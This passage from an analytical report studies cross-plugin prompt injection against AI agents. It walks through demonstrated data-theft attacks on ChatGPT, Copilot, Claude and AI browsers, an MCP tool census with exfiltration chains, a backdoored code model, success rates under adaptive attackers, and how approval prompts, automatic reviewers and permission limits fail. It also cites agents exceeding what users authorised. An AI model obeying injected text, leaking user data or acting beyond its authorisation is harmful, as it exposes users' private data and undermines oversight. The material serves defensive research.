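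Anthropic had acted faster on a related flaw that spring. LayerX found that a malicious extension could send Claude commands that appeared to come from Anthropic's website. LayerX reported the flaw on April 27, and Anthropic released a patched version on May 6, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*.

The other two July findings were not plugin attacks. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep used ten poisoned examples and less than £75 to retrain a downloadable model to write code with a hidden security hole. PromptArmor counted changes to connectors and found no attack.

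With the fake clicks, the model behaved correctly and the fault lay in the system around it. The Next Web argues that this is true of all four cases, but the personal agent's model followed a stranger's instructions, and Paxton-Fear's team had changed the model itself.

### Browsers and office assistants since August

On August 5, 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and browser assistants: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot Edge. In one demonstration, an email led Claude in Chrome to extract a user's Gmail data, share their Google Drive with the attacker and compromise their Slack and Claude accounts, the news site CTech reported. In another, a calendar invitation gave the researchers access to a Comet user's local files and password manager.

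Agents that work in a browser where the user has already signed in can reach many accounts without any plugins. The same-origin policy keeps websites apart, but an agent can read one site and act on another. Zenity showed the flaw on Comet in March, according to Notebookcheck. Callahan reports in Forkast that some vendors declined to patch it.

Office assistants have also had repeated problems. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that made Atlassian's agent leak Jira tickets and documents, even though the organisation's limits on web search should have applied. Varonis, another security company, found two ways to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot assistants, each requiring one click from the user. The first, in June, exposed emails, meeting details and login codes (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). The second affected the free consumer version.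 Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released the final fix on August 18, 2026 (Kantra, 2026, *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*).

In the most recent case, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on December 3, 2026. Copilot can read a company's email, chats and files, and each attack started with an email that it retrieved while answering an ordinary request. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. A sandbox that should have blocked outbound traffic failed to do so, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Microsoft fixed the three routes on September 17, November 11 and November 15.

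Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, a very similar attack on the same product, by June 2025. Copilot put private data in the address of a link or image, and Microsoft's filter missed one way of writing such addresses. ChatGPT's history is much the same, with ZombieAgent following ShadowLeak. In both products, the fix blocked one route for leaking data, but the model could still follow hostile text, and researchers found another route within about a year.

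### Which cases crossed from one plugin to another?

The last column of the table uses a strict test, which requires text from one plugin to lead the model to use the permissions of another, separately connected plugin.

| Case | Entry | Permission borrowed | Way out | Finder | Vendor's response | Crossed plugins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebPilot and Zapier, 2023 | Web page | Read email through Zapier | Web request through WebPilot | Rehberger | Zapier added confirmation | Yes |
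| Chat with Code, 2023 | Web page | Change GitHub repositories | Private code became public | Rehberger | OpenAI removed the plugin | Yes |
| GitHub MCP, May 2025 | Public issue | Read private repositories | Public pull request | Invariant Labs | GitHub later added secret scanning | No, one plugin did everything |
| Jira and Cursor, August 2025 | Support ticket | Read the company's code | Web request | Zenity | Cursor advised using trusted sources | No, plugin to built-in tools |
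| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | Email | Read Gmail | Built-in browser | Radware | OpenAI fixed it | No, plugin to built-in tool |
| ZombieAgent, January 2026 | Email or shared file | Read Gmail, change memory | Built-in browser | Radware | OpenAI fixed it | No, plugin to built-in tools |
| Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Hostile text read by the agent | Create file links, send email | Image in the user's own mail | Described by Willison | No fix reported | No, between Microsoft services |
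| Sentry, June 2026 | Fake error report | Run commands | Any route open to the commands | Tenet | No fix reported | No, plugin to built-in tool |
| Planted memory, July 2026 | Email | Change memory | None needed | Academic team | No fix reported | No, plugin to built-in tool |
| Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | Fake click | Read Gmail, Docs and Calendar | None described | Manifold | Unpatched in July | No, between browser extensions |
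| AI browsers, August 2026 | Email, invitation or web page | Use signed-in accounts | Shared files, among others | Zenity | Some vendors declined to patch | No, between websites |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Read mail, chats and files | Image, file link or code | Cato | Microsoft fixed all three routes | No, within Copilot |

Only Rehberger's two attacks pass. Croce and South's bank-balance theft and Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration with a second, malicious plugin fail only because the researchers wrote the malicious plugins themselves.

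The strict test leaves out attacks that work in nearly the same way. In ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's built-in browser did the job that the WebPilot plugin had done in 2023. When an agent comes with a browser, a memory and a command line, an attacker needs only one connector to bring in the malicious text. A user with one plugin can therefore be exposed to much the same attack as a user with several.

### Evidence of real attacks

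All the attacks in the table were researchers' demonstrations, and none of the reports documents a theft from a real victim. Invariant Labs, for instance, stole from an account it had set up for the purpose. Tenet's work came closest to real organisations. Cato knew of no criminal use of the ReLeak attacks. The unwanted GitHub issue in 2023 did affect a real user, but apparently no attacker was involved.

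Criminals are clearly interested in attacking AI agents. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that they were developing tools to do so. Infosecurity Magazine, which published Muncaster's article, had reported in April that researchers had found ten prompt injection payloads in the wild. The fake invoices that Sublime Security observed in October were also real attempts. However, an attempt is not evidence that the attack worked.

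The lack of documented thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened, because plugin logs can look normal after such an attack and victims may have no reason to investigate.

Criminals may also have had little need for such attacks, because simpler methods work. LayerX found more than 30 malicious browser extensions that posed as AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and had been installed 260,000 times in total. The extensions gave remote servers access to people's browsing, according to eWeek's *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail*. Because users installed the extensions themselves, the attackers did not have to manipulate a model or use another plugin's permissions.

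## How often do these attacks succeed, and how many tools can be combined?

Researchers have measured how many public tools could let in hostile text, read private data or send data out during a data theft, and how often models obey hostile text from one tool by calling another.

### A census of MCP tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, counted the MCP tools that could take part in such a theft. They divide the attack into three phases. Ingestion uses an entry tool, collection uses a private-data tool, and disclosure uses an outbound tool. In their example, a user asks for social media posts about a security conference. One of the posts leads the agent to open a configuration file containing access keys and email it to the attacker. The user hasn't installed anything malicious, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which plugins the user has.

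The researchers built a system, MCP-SEC, to count the tools that could serve each phase of the attack. It collected 1,360 servers from two hosting sites and one open-source list, keeping only those packaged to run with a single command. These servers offered 12,230 tools. A language model read each tool's description and input fields and decided which of the three phases the tool could serve, if any. Three people then reviewed the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. They accepted 85.5% of the labels the model assigned, and the model missed about 2% of the labels they considered correct.

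This left 5,666 tools that looked risky but had not yet been tested. MCP-SEC then tested them in Cursor with a request that named the tool. Where possible, it also planted fake secrets or marked text that would show up in the logs. Another round of human review confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) had done what one of the phases requires. These tools came from 370 servers (27.2% of all servers).

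| What the tool can do | Tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 |

Only two tools could do all three phases. One of them runs commands on the user's computer, so it can download a page, read a file or upload one. Nearly all the others covered a single phase, so an attacker would usually have to combine tools, often from different servers.

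Choosing one tool of each kind gives 487 × 406 × 190, or about 37.6 million possible routes, but nobody has all these tools installed. If a user picked servers at random from the 1,360, the chance of having all three kinds would be about 5% with five servers, 21% with ten and 60% with twenty. The true chance is probably higher, because real users tend to want email and chat, and 37% of the communication and email servers had a confirmed outbound tool. Many agents also come with a browser or a command line, which can provide a missing kind of tool.

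### What "exploitable" means here

Zhao and colleagues call the 1,062 tools exploitable because of their normal functions, not because they are defective. A file reader, for example, is on the list because it can read files. Li and Liao used "vulnerable" in a similar sense in their study of 66 tools. Zhao and colleagues' census also doesn't show that a model would use any of these tools for an attacker, because in this part of the study the user made the request and named the tool.

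The figure of 1,062 is probably too low as a count of capabilities. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers had trouble getting, for example because registration required a credit card. Others depended on complicated software or didn't run reliably. The census also left out plugins that run only on their makers' servers, which includes many of the connectors in ChatGPT's directory.

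Some of the confirmed tools would be awkward to use in a real attack. One outbound tool, for example, creates a folder in a user's record collection on the music site Discogs. The folder's name could carry stolen data, but few ordinary tasks would lead a model to put it there.

### Ten chains of real tools

To test whether models would carry out such attacks, the researchers assembled ten tool chains, favouring popular servers. Nine randomly combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from one Microsoft 365 server. For each chain, they wrote a hostile page or message and asked Cursor to fetch it. They repeated this ten times, using Cursor's default model with approval prompts turned off.

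Zhao and colleagues emphasise that nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it through Gmail, worked eight times out of ten. The chain ending in the Discogs folder never worked. They conclude that attacks succeed more often when the tools' functions are related, so some of the 37.6 million routes are much more dangerous than others.

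Researchers also tested the web page, file and Gmail chain on seven models in five agents, using three styles of wording and five attempts each. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75 attempts and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked it in 75 attempts each. The agent usually made less difference than the model, but GPT-4.1 was an exception, with nine of its 12 failures in Codex.

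These models are now old, and 75 attempts are too few to establish that a model is safe. If such attacks succeeded 4% of the time, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that 75 independent attempts would all fail.

### Fixed attacks on current models

Larger tests exist for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people write prompt injections against leading models, and it built the benchmark from 1,804 of the attacks that transferred well between models. The benchmark's 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The attacker's aims include stealing data, destroying it and making unwanted payments.

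The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 0.0% after 15 attempts in the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to a shopping or email agent. Most of its failures came from operating a computer through the screen, where the rate was 4.1%.

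Anthropic published the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models had no filters specifically for prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had some. Attacks from the contests often suit the models contestants targeted, so Anthropic left those models out to make the comparison fairer.

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date quickly. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate had risen to 4.8% for Opus 5 and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Fable 5. Some of the increase may come from other changes in how Gray Swan ran the test, but the new attacks are the obvious explanation.

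Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 also improved, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the detailed figures here are for the previous version.

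### Attackers that adapt

Anthropic warns that testing with fixed attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fall for new ones. It also tests its models with Shade, a Gray Swan system that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new models, with 200 attempts per scenario.

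The results for Fable 5.1 vary widely. The filters in the last column check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic used its full auto mode, which also checks the model's tool calls.

| Test | What the attacker knows | Attempts per scenario | Success without filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Fixed attacks, developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None |
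| Computer use | Trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Coding, older Shade | Trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, newer Shade | Trained for longer on the same scenarios, with more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |

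The success rate for a single attempt on Fable 5.1 ranges from under 0.1% to 57%, depending on the test. Much of the difference between the two coding tests comes from the attacker's training, since the scenarios are the same. The rate also depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. With filters on, the newer Shade succeeds in about one attempt in eight, but given 200 attempts it succeeds in nine scenarios out of ten.

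Fable 5.1's coding results include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a separate classifier to stop people from misusing its models for hacking, and when it flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the newer Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the safeguard against hacking had exposed users to these attacks.

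Fable 5.1 might not have resisted every attack, since the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive ones and left it with the easier ones. Users of the product get both models together, so the higher rate is the relevant one for them.

None of these tests exactly matches the lamp example. An attack that uses a poisoned file to make a coding agent run a command needs only one harmful call, while the lamp attack needs two, from different plugins. Shaikh and Montaruli's test of poisoned tool descriptions is closer in that respect, but its attacks were fixed, so Fable 5's low rate there has the same weakness as a good score on Gray Swan's benchmark.

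### What a small success rate adds up to

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an agent may read hostile text many times. If each exposure succeeds with probability p, and the exposures are independent, the probability that at least one of n exposures succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding at each independent exposure, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% per exposure, it would take about 1,000 exposures to reach the same probability.

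Each additional step that can fail makes an attack less likely to succeed. If an attack takes three steps and each works half the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. Repetition can make up for this. Over ten independent exposures, the same chain has a 74% chance of working at least once.

Both calculations assume independence, which is only roughly true for exposures and often badly wrong for steps. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5's rate of 0.4% for one attempt would give 5.8% after 15 independent attempts, fairly close to the measured 4.8%. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Opus 5 failed in 0.18% of attempts. If those attempts were independent, that rate would mean at least one failure in about four of the 14 scenarios after 200 attempts each, but all five failures were in the same scenario. A model tends to have particular weaknesses,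 so an attack that has failed 50 times will probably fail again, while one that has worked once may work repeatedly.

Steps in a chain depend on each other much more. A model that has accepted the attacker's instruction usually carries out the rest of it, as the GPT-4 agent did in InjecAgent. Long chains therefore probably succeed more often than the 12.5% suggests. They do fail for other reasons, such as when a tool returns an error or a step makes no sense in the context, as with the Discogs folder.

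Only hostile content counts as an exposure. Most emails and product listings aren't hostile, so a typical user might take years to meet 100 attacks, and the model would probably change several times by then. Someone who publishes a contact address and has an agent read everything sent to it could meet 100 in a week.

Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect one victim on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, so an attacker could profit from a success rate that looks negligible to each recipient.

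### The case for training and filters

Companies that train models to resist injection can point to rapid progress. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a similar test in September, also with 200 attempts, Fable 5.1 failed in two of 14 scenarios. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, its employee Boris Cherny was more excited about the model's resistance to injection than about any of its other test scores, and called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a comment quoted by Willison (2026).

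Filters also cut the newer Shade's success rate, from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21% on Opus 5 and from 56.87% to 12.80% on Fable 5.1. Auto mode did better in the browser test, where none of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. It checks the text coming into the model and, separately, the calls going out, so an attack has to get past both checks. The commissioned test of auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent also recorded no successes.

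Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are much harsher than real attacks. Shade practises on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker typically doesn't know how the target has set up their agent, and each failed attempt risks detection.

Training and filters also have a practical advantage over stricter defences because they don't ban any combination of tools. A user can still buy Alice a mouse and email her the invoice.

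### The case against relying on them

In the February results, all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, even without any safeguards, VentureBeat reported. By September, Gray Swan had a better-trained attacker that succeeded in 91% of coding attempts against the newer Opus 5. The tests may have used different scenarios, but a low success rate covers only the attacks tested, so the February figure did not prove that coding agents were safe.

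Anthropic's argument about real attackers is sound for a company with an unusual private setup but weaker for popular products, where an attacker can open an account, connect the same common plugins and practise unnoticed. Radware did much the same with ShadowLeak, revising its email until the attack worked every time.

Newer models aren't always more resistant, either. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, though its safeguards closed the gap in practice. Anyone testing an agent would have to repeat the tests after every model upgrade, including upgrades to the older fallback model used when a classifier is triggered.

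Another weakness of filters is that most look for text resembling an instruction. Detectors therefore did little against the malicious tools in "Les Dissonances" and *ContextLeak*, which contained no obviously hostile instruction. Shade's attacks are injected instructions, so Anthropic's figures don't measure how its filters would handle a plugin that requests more data than it needs.

A second layer of checks helps less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If each layer independently misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both, but if the layers mostly miss the same attacks, the figure could be close to 10%. Auto mode's two layers inspect different things, which makes them less likely to fail together. The browser test can't confirm this because its attacks were developed against Opus 4.7, and an attacker who practised against auto mode itself might do better.

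In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted in its report on Opus 5's results. Training still helps, though. A mass-produced attack hidden in an email or a listing will now usually fail against one of the most resistant models with filters on, but it has a good chance of working within 15 attempts against many other models. Choosing a more resistant model is probably the easiest improvement for most people who run agents.

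An attack's success rate is a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do unattended. An attacker can keep sending emails to an agent that reads them automatically, so even an attack that rarely works may eventually succeed. If one success would be enough to empty an account or publish a company's files, the operator needs a limit on the agent's actions that still holds after the model has been deceived.

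## Do approval prompts and narrower permissions stop it?

Approval prompts and narrower permissions can block a harmful call even after hostile text has led the model to attempt it, because the harness or the plugin's server enforces them. Most products rely on one or both. But a prompt helps only if the user notices that something is wrong, and permissions have to be broad enough for the user's tasks.

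### What an approval prompt has to show

In the lamp example, the leak happens when the agent sends the email, so that is the call the user most needs to check. A prompt that only asks whether to allow the email plugin would be little help, because the user connected that plugin to send email. A useful prompt would show:

- the tool, so that the user can tell sending a message from searching the mailbox
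- the recipient's full address, and whether the user has written to it before
- all the data in the message, here the list of past orders
- the request the call is supposed to serve, here finding a desk lamp for under $40

The harness can copy the tool, recipient and data from the call into the prompt, but it must not shorten them. Cursor's dialogs shortened them, which hid an SSH key in one of Invariant Labs' tests and a chat history in another. Showing whose request the call serves is harder, because the call doesn't record which text led to it. The harness can at least show the user's own words beside the call. An explanation from the model would be less reliable, since a model that has accepted the seller's fake shop rule may describe the email as a normal part of buying a lamp.

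### Zapier's confirmation page

After Rehberger's 2023 attack, Zapier added a confirmation step on its own website. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif describes users going to Zapier's site to approve each request.

Zapier probably chose this design because a confirmation inside the chat has to pass through the model. The user types "yes", and the model reads it and calls the plugin. Zapier receives only the call, so it can't tell whether the user agreed or text on a web page caused the model to skip the question. On its own site, Zapier can check the user's login and get the answer directly from the user.

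Keeping the confirmation separate from the agent is harder now. An agent working in the user's signed-in browser might open the confirmation page and click the button itself, and an agent with access to the mailbox can read a code sent there. A separate confirmation would need something the agent can't reach, such as a fingerprint check on the user's phone.

Saif, a plugin developer worried about access to email, thought that approving every request made the product worse to use and asked if there was a middle ground.

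### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the calls are safe, so neither figure proves that users are careless. The important measure is how many dangerous calls users catch.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. It paid 1,053 testers to work on code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the real command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

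The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was plainly dangerous, while an email to a warranty address looks much more ordinary. The result makes it more plausible that most users would approve the calls in Croce and South's bank-balance experiment, though people may check a bank balance more carefully than a shell command.

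Many users also turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, 62% had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A shopper who turned off prompts for the email plugin's sending tool would lose the last chance to stop the leak.

Asking for approval less often might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap may not reflect attention alone. Still, since people catch fewer problems as the number of prompts grows, a shopping agent would do better to ask only before it pays or sends anything, rather than before every search.

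### Automatic reviewers

Claude Code and Codex can both use a model to review tool calls instead of asking the user to approve them. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results because hostile text comes in through them. It also removes the agent's explanations, since those of a deceived agent could lead the reviewer to approve a harmful call.

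In the lamp example, this reviewer would see a request for a lamp, a product search, a read of the order history and an email containing the orders. It could detect that the email doesn't fit the request without seeing the seller's paragraph. But a legitimate task could look just as odd. If the user asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail and Alice has written to ask for a light bulb, the reviewer sees a purchase that the user never mentioned and can't tell whether Alice or a stranger asked for it.

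Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automatic reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that an automatic reviewer can also mistake planted text for the user's consent.

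All 720 attack attempts against auto mode failed, but this is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the same attacks succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's newest models without any reviewer. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on it from 19.03%, when Codex had full access, to 5.83%, so about one attack in 17 still worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

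Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some of the difference may come from the kind of work people do in each mode.

For most users, an automatic reviewer is probably better than prompts they barely read. It is a weaker choice for someone who checks every call carefully, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. In October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's published figures cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer handles shopping and email.

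### Narrower permissions for the shopping and email plugins

A permission limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The table applies four common limits to the shopping and email pair.

| Limit | How it applies to the pair | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only scopes | The agent can read orders and mail but can't pay or send | Unwanted purchases and leaks by email | Leaks through any other outbound tool, such as a browser |
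| Separate tokens | The shop and the mail service each accept only their own token | Someone using a stolen shopping token to open the mailbox | Every attack that works through the model |
| Spending limit | The agent can spend up to $50 per purchase and $100 a month | Large losses | Purchases from the attacker's shop within the limit |
| Fixed recipient list | The agent can email only Alice and the user | Email sent straight to the attacker | Private data or harmful links sent to Alice, and unwanted purchases |

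Read-only scopes on both plugins would block all six attacks listed earlier for this pair, but the agent could no longer buy anything or send an invoice. People seem reluctant to give up abilities like these. About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server have enabled its read-only mode, according to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026).

A spending limit has to cover total spending as well as single purchases, or an attacker could get the agent to place several small orders.

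The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that an agent start with a few low-risk scopes and request more when it first needs them. The shopping plugin might start with product search and ask for payment access at the first purchase. But the agent's software should keep its existing scopes when it requests new ones, so after one purchase the agent could still have payment access the next time it reads a stranger's listing. If a server doesn't specify which scopes an agent needs at the start, the agent's software requests all the scopes the server supports, and the user has to spot the unnecessary ones on a consent screen.

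### When every permission is justified

To replace Alice's mouse, the agent has to read past orders, make a payment, and send email. Suppose the user caps the purchase at $50 and allows email only to Alice, so no permission is wider than the task requires.

A hostile listing could still lead the agent to buy the attacker's mouse for $49. It could also get the agent to send Alice the entire order history instead of one invoice, or to add a link to the attacker's website to a message Alice would trust because it came from a friend. Even a list with only the user's own address may not be enough, because an image in the message can leak data, as in the Copilot Cowork attack.

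Removing any of these permissions would break the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. A permission scope can allow emails to Alice, but it can't distinguish the invoice the user wanted from the order history the seller wanted.

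### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two limits combinations of permissions instead of single permissions. It requires supervision for any agent that handles untrusted input, has sensitive access and can change state or communicate. Meta reasons that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so the design has to prevent hostile text from leading an agent to access private data and then take outside action.

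Which property an agent gives up depends on its job. In Meta's examples, a research assistant browses the web and fills in forms, but its browser has none of the user's logins. An internal coding agent can change production systems but reads only material from approved authors. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it asks the user before booking anything and opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources.

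An agent can also change configuration during a task. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. A shopping agent could similarly search for lamps first and check old orders only after the harness has turned off payments and email. That wouldn't work for Alice's mouse purchase, because the agent has to pay and send the invoice after reading both the orders and the listings, so the rule requires approval from a person or some other reliable check.

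Evoke Security (2025) called the rule a good starting point but not enough, and objected that asking for approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's later study supports this objection. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm warnings, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents working in the background. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and is researching agents that could provide the oversight.

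The rule applies to one session at a time, and Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context. But an agent with memory can bring hostile text into the new session, as ChatGPT did in the ZombieAgent attack. Starting a new session therefore removes untrusted input only if the agent's memory contains none.

The rule is still useful because it makes developers examine the whole agent instead of each plugin separately.

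### What the MCP specification requires

The MCP specification of July 28, 2026 separates what developers must do from what they should do. The table combines rules from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). "Client" here means the agent's software.

| Subject | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | Nothing | A person should be able to refuse any call, and clients should ask before sensitive operations |
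| Tool inputs | Servers must validate them | Clients should show them to the user before the call |
| Tool results | Servers must sanitise them | Clients should validate them before the model sees them |
| Labels such as "read-only" | Clients must distrust them unless they trust the server | Servers may provide labels |
| Access tokens | Servers must accept only tokens issued for them, and must not pass those tokens on | Model Context Protocol makes authorization itself optional |
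| Changes to tools | The list of tools must not vary from one connection to another | Servers may change the list over time |

Most of the specification's firm requirements apply to servers, which can do little about cross-plugin attacks. A mail server that validates its inputs will find a properly formatted address and message. A shopping server must sanitise its results, but the specification doesn't define sanitising in a way that would distinguish the seller's paragraph from an ordinary product description. A malicious plugin maker can ignore the rules. Only the client handles text from both plugins, and the specification mostly gives it recommendations rather than requirements.

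A draft of the Model Context Protocol specification's overview from shortly before the July release has a seemingly stricter but non-binding rule that applications must obtain explicit consent before they run any tool. The rule's "must" is in lower case, and the word is binding in the specification only in capital letters. According to the draft, the protocol also can't enforce its security principles.

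The specification does cover one kind of confused deputy, an MCP server that connects many clients to another company's service under one shared identity. An attacker may be able to exploit a user's earlier consent to get access through such a server, so the server must get consent for each client separately. That doesn't help when the model is the deputy, because the user has already approved the client.

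The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A shopping server, for example, now tracks a cart by giving the model an identifier to send back with later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read or plant such an identifier could misuse it. The headline is accurate only for servers that don't check who is calling, since the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of identity. Kale's broader argument, that the revision leaves more of the enforcement to developers, is more convincing.

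Better tool labels could help clients spot dangerous combinations. In March 2026, no client showed even the existing labels in its approval prompts, but five proposals for new labels or related features were open. Some of these would let a client detect when a session has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The Model Context Protocol project cautions that a dishonest server can mislabel its tools, so labels can't replace enforced limits.

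### What OWASP advises

In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the top ten security risks for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). The list includes behaviour hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse, and a cross-plugin attack can involve all three. The recommended protections include strict input validation, least privilege and human oversight, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

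OWASP also introduces "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, limited tasks. This adds to least privilege, which limits what an agent can do, by also limiting what it can do without asking. For example, a shopping agent might have permission to pay but use it only while the user is present.

Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates tool misuse with an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents outside the company. The agent needs to read documents and send email, so least privilege alone wouldn't remove either permission. Under least agency, the company could let it email invoices to existing customers but require staff approval for any new address. These requests would be fairly rare, so staff would have a better chance of noticing a strange one.

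## Can each plugin be given its own separate context?

Approval prompts and narrower permissions leave every plugin's text in one context. Several research systems split the context instead, so the lamp seller's paragraph reaches only a model that cannot send email. Splitting is fairly easy for plugins that never need each other's data, but it gets harder when a task combines them, which is usually why the user connected both.

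### How IsolateGPT handles a request

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner suggested context isolation after studying ChatGPT's plugins, then built a version of it with two colleagues. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, which has a trusted hub and a separate "spoke" for each plugin. The hub takes the user's requests and contains a language-model planner and a memory of past interactions. Each spoke runs one plugin in its own process, with its own model instance and memory.

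The hub and the spokes also have operators, which are ordinary programs without a language model. Only operators exchange messages, and every message between two spokes goes through the hub. An operator checks that a message has the right format and passes it on, so instructions in the message can't change what the operator does.

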